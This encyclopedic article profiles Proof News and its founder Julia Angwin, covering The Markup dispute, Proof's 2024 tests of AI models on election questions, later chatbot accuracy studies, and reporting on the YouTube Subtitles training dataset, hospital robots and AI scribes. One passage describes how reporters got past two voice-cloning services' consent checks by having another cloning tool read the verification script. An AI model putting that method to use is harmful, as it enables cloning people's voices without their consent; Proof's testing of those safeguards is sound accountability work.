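# Proof News, the nonprofit newsroom founded by Julia Angwin

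## How Julia Angwin came to found Proof News

Proof News is an American nonprofit newsroom funded mainly by grants and donations. Its reporters investigate how artificial intelligence affects people at work, in schools, in hospitals and in their dealings with the police. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin launched it on 27 February 2024. According to Proof News' *Team* page, she is now its executive director, and Annie Gilbertson, who like Angwin came from the newsroom The Markup, leads the investigations as managing editor. Angwin founded Proof primarily around a method rather than a subject, and its *About* page ties the present focus on AI to a relaunch in 2026.

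Many of Proof News's stories are about AI models, here meaning systems that are trained on large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. A model's training data is the text, images or recordings a company uses to build it.

### Programmers in the newsroom

Angwin grew up in Silicon Valley, studied mathematics at the University of Chicago and expected to write software for a living. The student newspaper took her on because she knew its layout program. She told the podcast It's All Journalism, in *Journalists need to show their work to earn readers' trust*, that investigative stories later struck her as "just proofs", in which a reporter has a hypothesis and gathers as much original evidence for it as possible.

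Angwin spent 13 years at The Wall Street Journal, where in 2010 she built a team that paired programmers with reporters. The team produced a three-year series on companies that track people online. In 2014 she moved to ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, and set up a similar team, according to Nieman Lab's *Former ProPublica journalists are launching a newsroom* (2018). She usually worked with Jeff Larson, a data journalist. They and their colleagues found racial bias in software that scores criminal defendants for risk, and showed that advertisers could use Facebook's tools to discriminate illegally by race. Journalism like this, which collects data to test how automated systems treat people, is now called algorithmic accountability reporting.

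Angwin wanted programmers involved from the start of an investigation, and she explained why to Schmidt (2018) in *Watch out, algorithms*. In every newsroom where she had worked, reporters formed a view from a few anecdotes and then ordered figures from the data desk "like it's a hamburger". If the figures contradicted the anecdotes, a fight followed. More often there were no figures, because the only company that held them had no reason to share them. Reporters therefore needed technical staff early on to work out what to ask and how to collect the answer. Her team at ProPublica consisted of Larson, a half-time programmer, and an occasional researcher, but she wanted a newsroom of twenty. She and ProPublica discussed the idea and concluded, sadly but without anger, that she should build it elsewhere.

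### The Markup, 2018 to 2023

Angwin and Larson left in April 2018 without any money. By September they had $23 million for The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that would investigate how technology affects society. Craig Newmark, the founder of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, gave $20 million of it. They had also brought in a third co-founder, Sue Gardner, the former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Gardner became chief executive. According to Angwin, Gardner would stay only if she had that title, and Angwin gave up control of the project in return for the promise of a contract that would protect her job as editor-in-chief.

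The contract never came, and the partnership broke down before The Markup had published any articles. Angwin says that on 29 March 2019 Gardner asked her to step down and write opinion columns. She refused. On 22 April Gardner fired her by email, and Larson took over as editor. Five of the seven editorial staff resigned in protest.

Angwin gave her side in a letter to Newmark, written before she was fired. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) printed it in full in *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019). She wrote that Gardner wanted The Markup to be a "cause" rather than a "publication", rated job applicants more highly the more negative they were about technology companies, and had urged headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire". Angwin had objected for months, and she saw the attempt to remove her as retaliation.

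Gardner and Larson denied all of this. Gardner told The New York Times, in *Julia Angwin Is Out as Editor of New Tech Watchdog Site* (2019), that the mission had not changed and that the "dumpster fire" line came up only as a hypothetical in a conversation about tone. In a longer interview for CJR's *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), she shared her meeting notes and the spreadsheet of applicants. She said the spreadsheet scored applicants on many things, and that she had asked for their views of the industry because so much technology reporting repeats press releases. Her complaint was about Angwin's management. She said that by December 2018 Angwin had made only three of seven planned hires, had spent almost a month of the first year away from the office, and had resisted formal performance reviews. Larson's account, quoted at length in Roush's *New Markup editor Larson* (2019),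 is harsher. He wrote that the founders had planned on 24 editorial staff and a launch in early 2019, but in April they still had no finished stories in reserve. He also wrote that he had accepted management coaching and that Angwin had refused it.

Angwin disputed the details, saying she had never refused performance reviews, had read several of the management books Gardner recommended and had been in touch with a coach since December. But she conceded to CJR that meetings were not her favourite thing and that she could have been a better manager.

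The two accounts are more compatible than they sound, since an editor can be behind on hiring and also be in a real dispute about advocacy. The evidence for the delay is fairly good. Even the staff who backed Angwin and said she had kept them on track were by then preparing for a July launch, months after the original date. The evidence for a turn to advocacy is weaker. Nobody disputes that Gardner asked applicants what they thought of technology companies, but the only evidence on whether she favoured hostile answers is the conflicting word of two founders. Angwin was also less certain when she spoke to CJR than in her letter. She said she did not know where the argument over advocacy would have ended and that a compromise might have been possible. Neither side's account of whether the firing came without warning is easy to follow. Gardner said that talks about a different role had begun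 in December. Angwin told the Times that nobody had ever offered her one, which is hard to reconcile with her own account of the columnist's job.

The Markup had no governing board yet, so Angwin appealed to its largest donor, Newmark. He told reporters at first that he was ethically obliged to keep quiet, according to Axios' *Behind-the-scenes turmoil at Big Tech watchdog site The Markup* (2019). Then more than 145 journalists and researchers signed a letter supporting Angwin, and The Markup's funders announced that they would reassess their grants. On 24 May Newmark tweeted that Gardner and Larson were no longer with the organisation (Roush, *Angwin in talks to return to The Markup*, 2019). On 6 August The Markup (2019) announced that Angwin was back as editor-in-chief, with the media lawyer Nabiha Syed as president. Both would report to an independent board that did not exist yet. The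 funders and staff had decided who would run The Markup, and nobody ever ruled on which account of the spring was right.

The site finally went live on 25 February 2020. Its first investigation examined the formula the insurer Allstate used to adjust car-insurance prices, and the reporters published their data and code with it, according to Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020). Angwin ran the newsroom for about two more years. In April 2022, The Markup (2022) told its supporters that she was becoming editor-at-large, a role in which she would advise and write the weekly newsletter. Syed, who signed the announcement, gave no reason for the change. Steve Adler, formerly of Reuters, filled in as editor until Sisi Wei took the post that August (Nieman Lab, 2022). On 4 February 2023, Angwin said goodbye to her readers in a newsletter letter listing ten lessons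 from five years of trying to do journalism by the scientific method (The Markup, 2023). She wrote that she was leaving "to pursue other projects".

### Starting again

Later that month, Angwin told her mailing list in *An update from Julia Angwin* that she had begun writing opinion pieces for The New York Times and joined the Brown Institute at Columbia's journalism school, where she planned to "cook up some cool new projects". Proof was online a year later.

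Proof News is the second newsroom Angwin founded on the scientific method. She gave her main reason for starting it in the Reuters Institute's *Julia Angwin fears the public sphere is about to get worse*, an interview from March 2024. Throughout her career, she said, outsiders had seen her as a technology reporter. She now wanted "the methods – and not the topic – first", because readers no longer believe a journalist on the strength of her beat. This is why she chose the name Proof, and why each story has an "ingredients label", a box that states its hypothesis and its limits. In The Journalist's Resource's *Proof News founder Julia Angwin on trust in journalism, the scientific method*, she said she did not think she could rebuild trust in big journalistic institutions, so each story would have to earn it separately. As a new newsroom, Proof had no established reputation to rely on anyway.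 It planned to cover subjects beyond technology, such as climate change and corporate accountability, but its first investigation was about AI models, and since 2026 AI has been its stated subject.

Her other reason was control. She had lost a newsroom once after handing over the top job, and at Proof she made herself both chief executive and editor-in-chief. She told Nieman Lab (*Proof News is Julia Angwin's attempt to bring the scientific method*, 2024) that this gave her more say over Proof's direction than she'd had as an editor with a boss. That remark fits her year under Gardner better than the period after August 2019, when the plan was for her and Syed to both report to the board.

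Proof started small, with six people, because that was what Angwin could afford. She told the Reuters Institute that "there was a lot more money floating around in nonprofit news" when she launched The Markup in 2018. Foundations had long ignored journalism because it used to make a profit, and those that had begun to give were funding local news, which they saw as the most urgent need. Angwin thought that was great, but it did not help her because she was not doing local news.

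### Witnesses, storytellers and analysts

Proof launched with a statement of purpose by Angwin, *A Letter From Our Founder*. She begins with the collapse of the news business, in which revenues have fallen, newsrooms are closing in record numbers and the public has stopped trusting what is left. She places some of the causes outside journalism, such as an advertising industry that takes the income and social media companies that push news down the feed. But she writes that journalists should also ask what purpose they serve.

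Angwin argues that journalists exist to hold power to account, and that they have done so in three roles. As witnesses, they use their press passes to see what the public cannot. As storytellers, they use their sources to tell stories that would otherwise go untold. As analysts, they use experience and persistence to make sense of complicated systems. Because anyone can now publish, social media is full of first-hand accounts and personal stories, many from people whom the press used to ignore. But readers lack a way to tell whether the stories in their feeds are typical or unusual, and power increasingly works through systems that nobody can understand just by looking. Angwin therefore thinks journalists can add most through analysis. She does not tell them to give up the other two roles, but she considers this one more important.

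In an example Angwin gave the Reuters Institute, some immigrants commit a crime and the report of it may be true, but a number of outlets then falsely present it as part of a crime wave. More eyewitnesses cannot settle whether there is a crime wave, because that depends on how many such crimes there are, among how many people, and whether the number is rising. A feed cannot settle it either, since it shows people whatever holds their attention. Angwin expected AI to make the problem worse, because AI models are rather good at telling stories and will produce more of them.

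The argument seems right for claims about how common something is, but it works less well for claims that something happens at all. Angwin's own farewell letter to readers of The Markup contains a counterexample. Edward Snowden had access to a secret court document and leaked it, and that single document was enough to prove that American intelligence agencies were collecting the country's call records, so no sample was needed.

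The claim that witnesses are plentiful also overlooks access. They are plentiful only where people with phones happen to be. In *Rethinking the News* (2026), a letter to her subscribers, Angwin pointed to citizens who film the police and post the results on TikTok. This supports her claim for policing in the street, but not for a prison, a night shift in a nursing home or a meeting where managers decide to buy a piece of software. She partly concedes this in her founder's letter when she writes that press passes let journalists see what the public cannot. In the same letter she laments newspaper closures, but a town that loses its newspaper loses the person whose job was to sit through the council meeting, and there is no particular reason why a volunteer with a phone would go instead. She offers no count of first-hand accounts by place or subject. There could be a glut overall and still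 a shortage where a reporter would be most useful, and the foundations that favoured local news were presumably betting on that.

Data analysts also need witnesses. Angwin told Breaking Math's *Can Math Save Journalism?* that three anecdotes are a tip and not proof, but she wrote in her farewell letter that the best investigations begin with a tip or a hunch, and that knocking on doors was still "incredibly valuable". The Markup's study of Facebook's recommendations relied on witnesses too. More than 1,000 people agreed to share what Facebook had shown them, in a form that could be counted.

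Proof's recent work has a similar emphasis. Shapiro's (2024) appeal to donors, *Your support enables Proof to investigate the social impacts of AI*, which Proof revised in May 2026, puts the "voices of everyday people" first and lists nurses, therapists, law enforcement officers and housekeepers among those its reporters talk to. The stories Proof News listed by October 2026 include one about nurses who unplugged a hospital robot and another about mothers in India who went without food benefits because a face scan failed to match. Few of these people were likely to appear in anyone's feed before a reporter interviewed them.

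## The scientific method in journalism and the election test of 2024

In her founding letter, Angwin set out a procedure for the analytical journalism she wanted. Under it, reporters start with a hypothesis that evidence could disprove. They build software to collect data and use statistics to analyse it. They ask outside experts to review the work before publication, and they release the data so that others can build on it.

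Proof News uses a hypothesis to keep the question small. Angwin told the Reuters Institute that what AI will do to jobs is too big a question for a reporter. Somebody could answer the narrower question of why AI has not replaced radiologists, despite repeated predictions that it would.

The ingredients label summarizes the procedure in five entries: hypothesis, sample size, techniques, key findings and limitations. According to Proof News' *Why News Needs an Ingredients Label*, the label gives readers what they need to understand how the reporters reached their result. Angwin considers the limitations the most important entry.

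In her letter, Angwin said that Proof borrows the idea of peer review. A few weeks later she told Nieman Lab that formal review was "not realistic" for journalists, who try to work faster than scientists can, and that the scientific method was "something I'm aiming toward but not aiming to achieve". The two statements are consistent if Proof's peer review is an informal reading by experts whom Proof picks. That would be much weaker than review at a journal, where an editor picks the reviewers and can reject the paper. But Proof also shows its findings before publication to the companies concerned, which have a strong incentive to look for mistakes.

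### Objectivity and Lippmann

Angwin says science is a better guide for reporters than objectivity. Following the journalist Wesley Lowery, she argues that newsrooms have turned objectivity into a performance, when it should be a commitment to rigorous procedures that counter everyone's biases. She quotes the columnist Walter Lippmann, who told reporters to model themselves on "the patient and fearless men of science".

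Angwin dates the quotation to 1922, the year of Lippmann's *Public Opinion*, but it comes from *Liberty and the News*, a short book he published in 1920. The error is minor, but the original context complicates her argument. In the sentence just before the quotation, Lippmann asks for a training in which "the ideal of objective testimony is cardinal". He saw objectivity and the scientific spirit as the same thing. The press critics Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, quoted in The Arts Fuse's *Walter Lippmann and the Need for Reliable News*, wrote that the concept later became "so mangled" that people used it to describe the very problem it was meant to correct. Angwin is therefore closer to reviving the old idea of objectivity than to replacing it.

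Lippmann also supplies a good argument for the ingredients label, in lines that Angwin did not quote. He writes that someone who cannot check an observer's facts should see whether the observer knows his limitations and realises that he saw only part of the event.

### Twenty-six questions for five models

Proof first tried the method in public on AI models and the 2024 American election. Angwin worked with Alondra Nelson, a scholar of AI policy who runs a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and they called their collaboration the AI Democracy Projects. On 25 January 2024 they brought more than 40 people to Columbia University, including state and local election officials from both parties, AI researchers and journalists.

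Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* describes the procedure in detail. Proof built software that sent each question to five models at once: Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral. The software used the models' APIs, which let programs send questions to a model directly instead of through the public chatbot.

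The organisers and testers wrote factual questions that a voter might ask. They drew on local election offices' help pages and lists of common misconceptions, and on recent local controversies. The testers worked in nine teams of two to six people, each sharing a screen. They checked the answers using web searches and the officials' knowledge, then voted aloud or by show of hands on whether each answer was inaccurate, incomplete, harmful or biased. "Inaccurate" covered misleading as well as untrue information, and "harmful" included anything that interfered with a person's access to their rights. A rating counted only if more than half the team voted for it. Proof dropped one of the 27 questions because the software failed to load two models' answers to it, which left 26 questions and 130 answers.

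Team majorities judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful, 38% incomplete and 13% biased. GPT-4 did best, with 19% of its answers judged inaccurate, compared with nearly half of Claude's and more than 60% for the other three models.

*Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Proof News' story on the test, gives many examples of the models' poor answers. One team asked where to vote in 19121, the zip code of a mostly Black neighbourhood in North Philadelphia. Gemini's answer was that the United States had no voting precinct with that code, and every tester on the team rated it harmful. Another team asked how to register in Nevada, and all five models got it wrong. Nevada has let people register on election day since 2019, but four of the models gave a cut-off weeks earlier. Llama 2's answer included same-day registration but wrongly added that voters would need proof of residency.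 Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, who was one of the testers, said that anyone who relied on such an answer close to election day "would have never voted".

The models answered only one question to every tester's satisfaction. It came from an imagined voter who worried that the 2020 election had been stolen, a conspiracy theory, and wanted evidence to share with people who disagreed. Proof suspected that the companies had installed safeguards for that subject.

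The story's ingredients label, in paraphrase, reads as follows.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | AI models cannot consistently give accurate, useful and fair answers about elections, and this creates risks for democracy |
| Sample size | 26 questions that a voter might ask, put to each of five models, for 130 rated answers |
| Techniques | Election officials and experts on AI and elections rated the answers for accuracy, harm, completeness and bias |
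| Key findings | More than half the answers were inaccurate and well over a third were harmful or incomplete; Gemini, Mixtral and Llama 2 were the least reliable |
| Limitations | The sample is small, comes from a single moment and may not be representative; nobody understands well how people use AI for election information |

In a longer report on the same test, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) added another limitation. They had used APIs, and the public chatbots might do better or worse.

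### Weak points in the design

The hypothesis was too easy to confirm. A model that gets 3 of 26 questions wrong has arguably failed to answer "consistently", so it is hard to imagine a result in January 2024 that would have counted against the hypothesis. The second half, about risks to democracy, went untested because no voters took part.

The testers did not rate search results alongside the models' answers, which would have made the test more rigorous. Angwin told the Reuters Institute that most of the questions would have got "a pretty decent result" from an ordinary Google search, and the story makes the same point about the rules on wearing a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas. That may well be true, but without ratings for search results, a reader cannot tell how much worse off a voter was for asking a model.

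The 51% also depends heavily on which questions the organisers asked. They did not choose the questions at random, and no list of all voters' questions exists. Seven teams each asked where to vote in a local zip code, which is hard for a model whose training data is months old, because polling places move. Questions taken from misconceptions and controversies are probably harder than average too. The testers also marked each answer only as accurate or inaccurate, so a long, mostly correct answer with one dead link could count the same as an invented polling place. Inaccurate answers were longer on average, roughly as one would expect under that rule.

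The testers could also see which company's model had produced each answer, and the answers always appeared in the same order. Proof admits both problems in its methodology and says that brand reputations or fatigue may have affected the ratings, but it left them off the label, which is the part most readers will see. The problems matter little for the plainest errors, such as Gemini's claim about North Philadelphia, which was false regardless of who rated it, but they matter more for the ranking of the models and for judgements of harm and bias, which the teams found difficult.

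The ranking is also shaky because 26 questions is a very small sample. A standard way to show this is a 95% Wilson interval, which gives the range of underlying error rates that fit an observed count reasonably well, assuming the questions are a random sample. The intervals below are an illustration calculated from Proof's percentages, and Proof did not publish them.

| Wrong answers out of 26 | Share wrong | 95% interval | Models at about this level |
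|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 8.5% to 37.9% | GPT-4 |
| 12 | 46% | 28.8% to 64.5% | Claude |
| 16 | 62% | 42.5% to 77.6% | Gemini, Llama 2, Mixtral |

Only the top and bottom rows clearly differ, and Claude could plausibly belong with either. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they leave out any error from the choice of questions. Proof cautioned that the differences among the four weaker models might not hold up in a more robust sample.

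Still, the ranking was the result Angwin most wanted to use. She told the Reuters Institute that public pressure was the only tool available, since the United States had chosen not to regulate these companies, and that they would compete on accuracy only if somebody pointed out the differences between them. The test let her point with some confidence to one difference, GPT-4's lead over the bottom three.

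Most of the experts who could have reviewed the project from outside were involved in it. Eight of the eleven members of its advisory board also rated answers. Burke (2024), who had taken part as a tester, covered the results for the Associated Press in *‘The chatbots are not ready for primetime’*.

### Meta's objection and the follow-up tests

Proof sent each company its model's answers and ratings before publication. Only Meta disputed the method. Its spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the results "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, and a voter would use the Meta AI chatbot. He said that when Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, most responses pointed people to official sources. Proof replied that developers build apps and websites on the models' APIs, so voters may be using the models without knowing it, and that researchers routinely test models this way.

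In March 2024 Proof put six of the questions to four public chatbots, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta AI linked to a government website every time, and Gemini told users to try a Google search. These answers gave little information but were not wrong, so Meta had described its product correctly. "Meaningless" was still too strong, because an app built on Llama 2 would not have had Meta AI's safeguards unless its developer added them.

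OpenAI and Anthropic did worse. Each had promised to direct voters to a particular nonpartisan website, but ChatGPT and Claude never did. Anthropic blamed "a couple of bugs" for the delay, and OpenAI did not respond. The hypothesis this time, that chatbots would follow their companies' policies, was much better than the first because it could be proven false, and it was false for two of the four companies.

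Proof also found that ChatGPT and Claude did better on some questions than the API versions had in January. For example, both correctly said that Texas bans campaign clothing near the polls. But Proof was comparing ChatGPT 3.5 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 with Claude 2, so it is hard to tell whether the better answers came from using the public products or from the change of model.

In September, Proof News tested five AI models with more than thirty questions, mostly about false claims concerning Kamala Harris. *AI Models Generate Misinformation about Presidential Candidates* reports that about 30% of the answers were unclear or wrong. GPT-4 cited a 2011 vote in Congress to explain a false claim about Harris and Medicare, but she was California's attorney general at the time. All five models answered incorrectly that no one had shot Donald Trump that July. That error mostly reflects the age of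 their training data, although only GPT-4's answer included a warning that its information might be out of date. Proof again queried the models through APIs, and Meta again complained.

The next month Proof and Nelson's lab worked with Factchequeado, a fact-checking group for Latino communities, to ask five models the same 25 questions in English and Spanish. At least two fact-checkers rated each answer, and a third broke ties. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reports error rates of 52% in Spanish and 43% in English. Some of the Spanish answers were about the wrong country: asked what a "federal only" voter is, a term from Arizona election law, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico. With only 125 answers in each language, the nine-point gap could be partly due to chance.

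The figures on Proof's label do not match those in its story. According to the label, half the Spanish answers were wrong, along with 40% of the English ones and 45% overall, while the story gives 52%, 43% and 48%. The conclusion is the same either way, but readers are supposed to be able to rely on the label. Proof's statements about North Philadelphia also conflict. In February it wrote that GPT-4 had answered the zip code questions "consistently accurately", but in March it reported that the experts had marked the model's answer for 19121 as inaccurate. Proof published the ratings, so a patient reader could check them to settle the discrepancy.

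For its last test, on 4 and 5 November 2024, Proof presented five public products with five false rumours about the election. Proof News' *What's Up With ChatGPT?* reports that ChatGPT was the only one that did not clearly reject any of the rumours. Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, debunked four and declined to answer the fifth. Five rumours are too few to rank the products, as Proof admits on the label, but the contrast between ChatGPT and Copilot suggests that what a company builds around a model can matter as much as the model itself, as Meta had argued.

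### Chatbots and voters in 2026

Companies have long since replaced all the models in these tests, so the 2024 figures are only of historical interest. The closest recent equivalent is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. In June 2026, the researchers asked six models 20 questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voters' questions, and the researchers wrote complete reference answers for these before they rated anything. They also let the models search the web.

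In English, 29% of the answers to ordinary questions fell short. Most of these were correct but incomplete, and 12% of all answers were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, did so between 61% and 66% of the time. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. The models were far better at rejecting false claims, and none endorsed more than 4% of those the researchers gave it in English.

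Proof's finding about Spanish has held up well. Across the six models, 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. That gap is wider than the one Proof found and is based on many more answers. Meta's objection still applies, because the researchers reached five of the six models by API, which they list as a limitation. They also chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the error rates they found are probably higher than the national average.

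*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a larger study of more than 150,000 answers from seven services that voters use, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search results. Of the October answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. These figures come from NPR's report on the study, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude was wrong about one time in three on voting questions and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

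Other researchers have found higher error rates. A study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). None of these rates can be compared directly with Proof's 51%, because the studies used different questions and definitions of an error. Models have very probably improved since 2024, but it is unclear by how much, and a voter's chance of getting a wrong answer still depends a lot on which chatbot they ask.

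### Present harms and larger risks

Angwin chose to test election answers partly because the wider debate about AI frustrated her. She told the Reuters Institute in March 2024 that the debate was "too focused on whether AI was going to kill us or not". People could have it, she said, but it was like working out how to regulate flying cars before regulating the cars already on the road. She wanted to test what AI was doing at the time.

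This is a good reason to run such tests. Many of the election officials came to Columbia worried about deepfakes and were shocked to find that the models got ordinary questions wrong, which they might not have learned otherwise. But people who fear an AI catastrophe mostly worry about what much more capable systems might do, and a model's mistake about registration in Nevada is hardly evidence about that either way. The comparison with flying cars also assumes that catastrophic AI is far off. Rules for flying cars can wait because nobody expects to see one soon, but people who worry about catastrophic AI think it could arrive soon, and that by the time anyone could test for the harm, it would be too late to prevent it.

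## Proof's reporting on training data and on AI at work

In July 2024, Proof examined data that companies had used to train AI models in *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*, reported by Annie Gilbertson and Alex Reisner and also published by Wired. The article covers YouTube Subtitles, a dataset that contains only the plain-text subtitles of 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels. It includes subtitles from Khan Academy, the BBC, 146 videos on a talking parrot's channel, and the YouTube star MrBeast.

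### The YouTube Subtitles dataset

Sid Black, the founder of the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, made the dataset with a script. He searched YouTube for 495 terms, including "cake recipe", "quantum chromodynamics" and "flat earth", and the script downloaded the subtitles the same way a viewer's browser does. YouTube's terms forbid automated access to its videos. EleutherAI included the dataset in the Pile, a free collection of text that also contains English Wikipedia and the emails of Enron employees.

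Gilbertson and Reisner linked the subtitles to the original videos and so identified whose work was in the dataset. They read companies' research papers and online posts to find out who had used it. Apple, Nvidia, Salesforce, Bloomberg, Databricks and Anthropic had written that they trained models on the Pile. Anthropic's spokesperson also confirmed to Proof that the Pile was used in its assistant Claude.

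This is strong evidence, because a company has little reason to invent such an admission. It is less clear which products were built with the subtitles. Apple's documents concerned OpenELM, a model it released in April 2024. Proof mentions that the release came weeks before Apple announced new AI features for iPhones and MacBooks, but gives no evidence that Apple built those features with the Pile. Proof warns on the story's ingredients label that it cannot list every company that used the data, because companies do not often disclose what they train on.

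Anthropic told Proof that YouTube's terms cover direct use of the platform, which is different from using the Pile, and referred questions about violations to the Pile's creators. Salesforce said it had used a publicly available dataset for "academic and research purposes". Proof pointed out that Salesforce released the resulting model to the public in 2022 and that people had since downloaded it at least 86,000 times. Nvidia declined to comment, and Apple, Bloomberg, Databricks and EleutherAI did not respond.

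Anthropic's distinction is fair, since EleutherAI downloaded the subtitles. Proof blurs it by writing that the AI companies used the material "despite YouTube's rules against harvesting". But the distinction does not address the creators' complaint that nobody had asked them. None of the creators Proof spoke to had known about the dataset, and Proof built a search tool so others could look for their own work in it. The educational channel Crash Course had 871 videos in the dataset, and David Pakman, who hosts a politics show, had nearly 160. The dataset also includes more than 12,000 videos that are no longer on YouTube, including work by at least one creator who had deleted everything they had ever put online.

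### An old dataset and a new reaction

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, wrote that the story was "nothing new", because the Pile was four years old and developers had been training models on it since before most people had heard of such models. He was struck by the response, and wrote that hardly anyone would have noticed four years earlier. Abigail Thorn, who makes the channel Philosophy Tube, wrote that she had lain on the floor and cried, and that the news had made her want to give up writing. She also wrote that the data had been sold to Apple and others. Willison corrected this, since EleutherAI had always given the data away, but he thought her reaction showed how strongly many creative people object to this use of their work.

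Willison is right that the companies had already disclosed the main fact. Proof's *How We Investigated the YouTube videos Swiped to Train AI* oversells the discovery when it says that YouTubers had long wondered whether AI companies had taken their work and that Gilbertson "has proven it". She and Reisner added the link between the dataset and particular people. Their search box let YouTubers check in a few seconds whether their work was included, which they were unlikely to learn from an Apple research paper that mentioned the Pile.

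Reisner had already reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that Books3, another part of the Pile, contained more than 180,000 books. In November 2024 he reported there that companies had trained models on the dialogue of more than 138,000 films and television episodes, according to Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025).

The hypothesis on Proof's label is that AI companies are using YouTube videos to build models that "may come to compete" with the videos' creators. The investigation confirmed that companies are using the videos this way, but it did not test the claim about competition, which the word "may" makes almost impossible to disprove.

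Many authors sued AI companies after the Books3 story, and defendants including Meta and OpenAI argued that copyright law's fair-use exception covered what they had done. In November 2025 the owners of three YouTube channels also sued Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025). They alleged that Nvidia had illegally bypassed protective measures to copy millions of videos for Cosmos, its video model, and cited internal messages that the news site 404 Media had published in August 2024. That case is about Nvidia's own copying of videos, so it raises a different question from the use of subtitles that EleutherAI had collected.

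In September 2026, Proof News reported on new evidence from The New York Times's copyright suit over training data, including technology workers' warnings that AI training might be history's "largest theft of labor".

### Cloning a voice without permission

Pakman had another reason to worry about AI. He had come across a TikTok clip in which a copy of Tucker Carlson's voice read one of Pakman's scripts word for word, and only one commenter seemed to realise it was fake. Whoever made the clip needed a voice-cloning tool and the script, but did not need the Pile.

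A few weeks earlier, Janus Rose had tested eight such services for Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, to see what would stop a user from cloning an identifiable person's voice. Many, including Eleven Labs' $5-a-month plan, asked users only to tick a box saying they had the right to use the voice. Respeecher, which sells to film and games companies, was the only one that seemed to verify permission. Descript and Veed made users read a script aloud, but Proof got past this by having another cloning tool read it.

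Veed's co-founder called that "an unrealistic use case", because anyone who could do it would already have a clone of the voice. This is a good answer for Veed and Descript, but not for the services that relied on a tick box. Eleven Labs said its $99-a-month professional version, which Proof did not test, has a stronger check.

Eight services is a small sample, as Proof says on the label, but the survey suited its question well. Readers could check the result by opening an account. NBC Miami reported in 2025 that a later survey had found safeguards that were easy to bypass in five of six leading tools.

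### Robots, note-taking and therapy transcripts

Since its relaunch in 2026, Proof has written mostly about people whose employers, doctors or governments use AI. That September, its homepage featured a project on AI and labour, which Proof described as stories about how technology companies "are affecting everyday people". Proof still covers training data as well. A July story was about Meta employees who found that the company was collecting their keystrokes to train AI models, and who petitioned it to stop.

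*Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, by Varsha Bansal, published by Proof News in June, reports on Moxi, a 300-pound robot that carries supplies, medicines and blood samples around hospitals. Its maker, Diligent Robotics, says nearly 100 Moxi robots have completed more than 1.3 million tasks. Atalia Lapkin, an intensive-care nurse at Good Samaritan hospital near Seattle, told Bansal that Moxi got lost in the corridors and stuck at the lifts, and eventually needed a person to walk with it. She and her colleagues did not trust it with blood samples, and another nurse said they mostly used it to send candy to other floors. Good Samaritan dropped the robot in July 2024, and Tacoma General, a hospital in the same system, dropped it in August 2025.

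Bansal quotes four nurses, two of them anonymously. Her best evidence is an email in which Tacoma General's managers told staff that "utilization of the robots was not extensive", because the managers had no obvious reason to side with the nurses. Together, the email and interviews show fairly convincingly that the robot failed at these two hospitals.

The evidence about other hospitals is much thinner. Proof contacted 14 that had used Moxi. Five said they still did and nine did not reply, so anywhere from none to nine may have stopped using it. Bansal also cites a researcher who found 19 Reddit users with direct experience of Moxi, all of them negative, but people with a complaint are more likely to post. She does not mention a 2020 American Nurses Association study in three Texas hospitals. According to *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, a DeepLearning.AI article, that study found that the robots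 made nurses more productive and reduced their feelings of burnout. The study dates from soon after Moxi's launch and does not change what happened near Seattle, but it is relevant to whether robots can help busy nurses.

Rebecca Plevin's *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists* came out in Proof News two weeks later. It covers Abridge's software, which transcribes medical visits and drafts the clinician's notes. Kaiser Permanente, the largest nonprofit health care organisation in the United States, announced in 2024 that it would introduce the software. Kaiser therapists told Plevin that patients might hold back if they knew the software was recording, that the transcripts could leak, and that managers might use the time saved to justify giving them more patients. One of them, Lisa Whelan, found the draft notes "pretty darn good" but wanted Kaiser to delete each recording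 once she had finished her note. A Kaiser spokesperson said that using the software was optional and that Kaiser kept documentation for "a limited period", but would not say how long. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) had covered the same software eight days before Plevin's article.

The interviews are good evidence of what some therapists fear, but they aren't evidence that the software has increased caseloads, and nobody in the story says it has. Plevin makes clear that some of the therapists were also taking part in a union campaign over AI.

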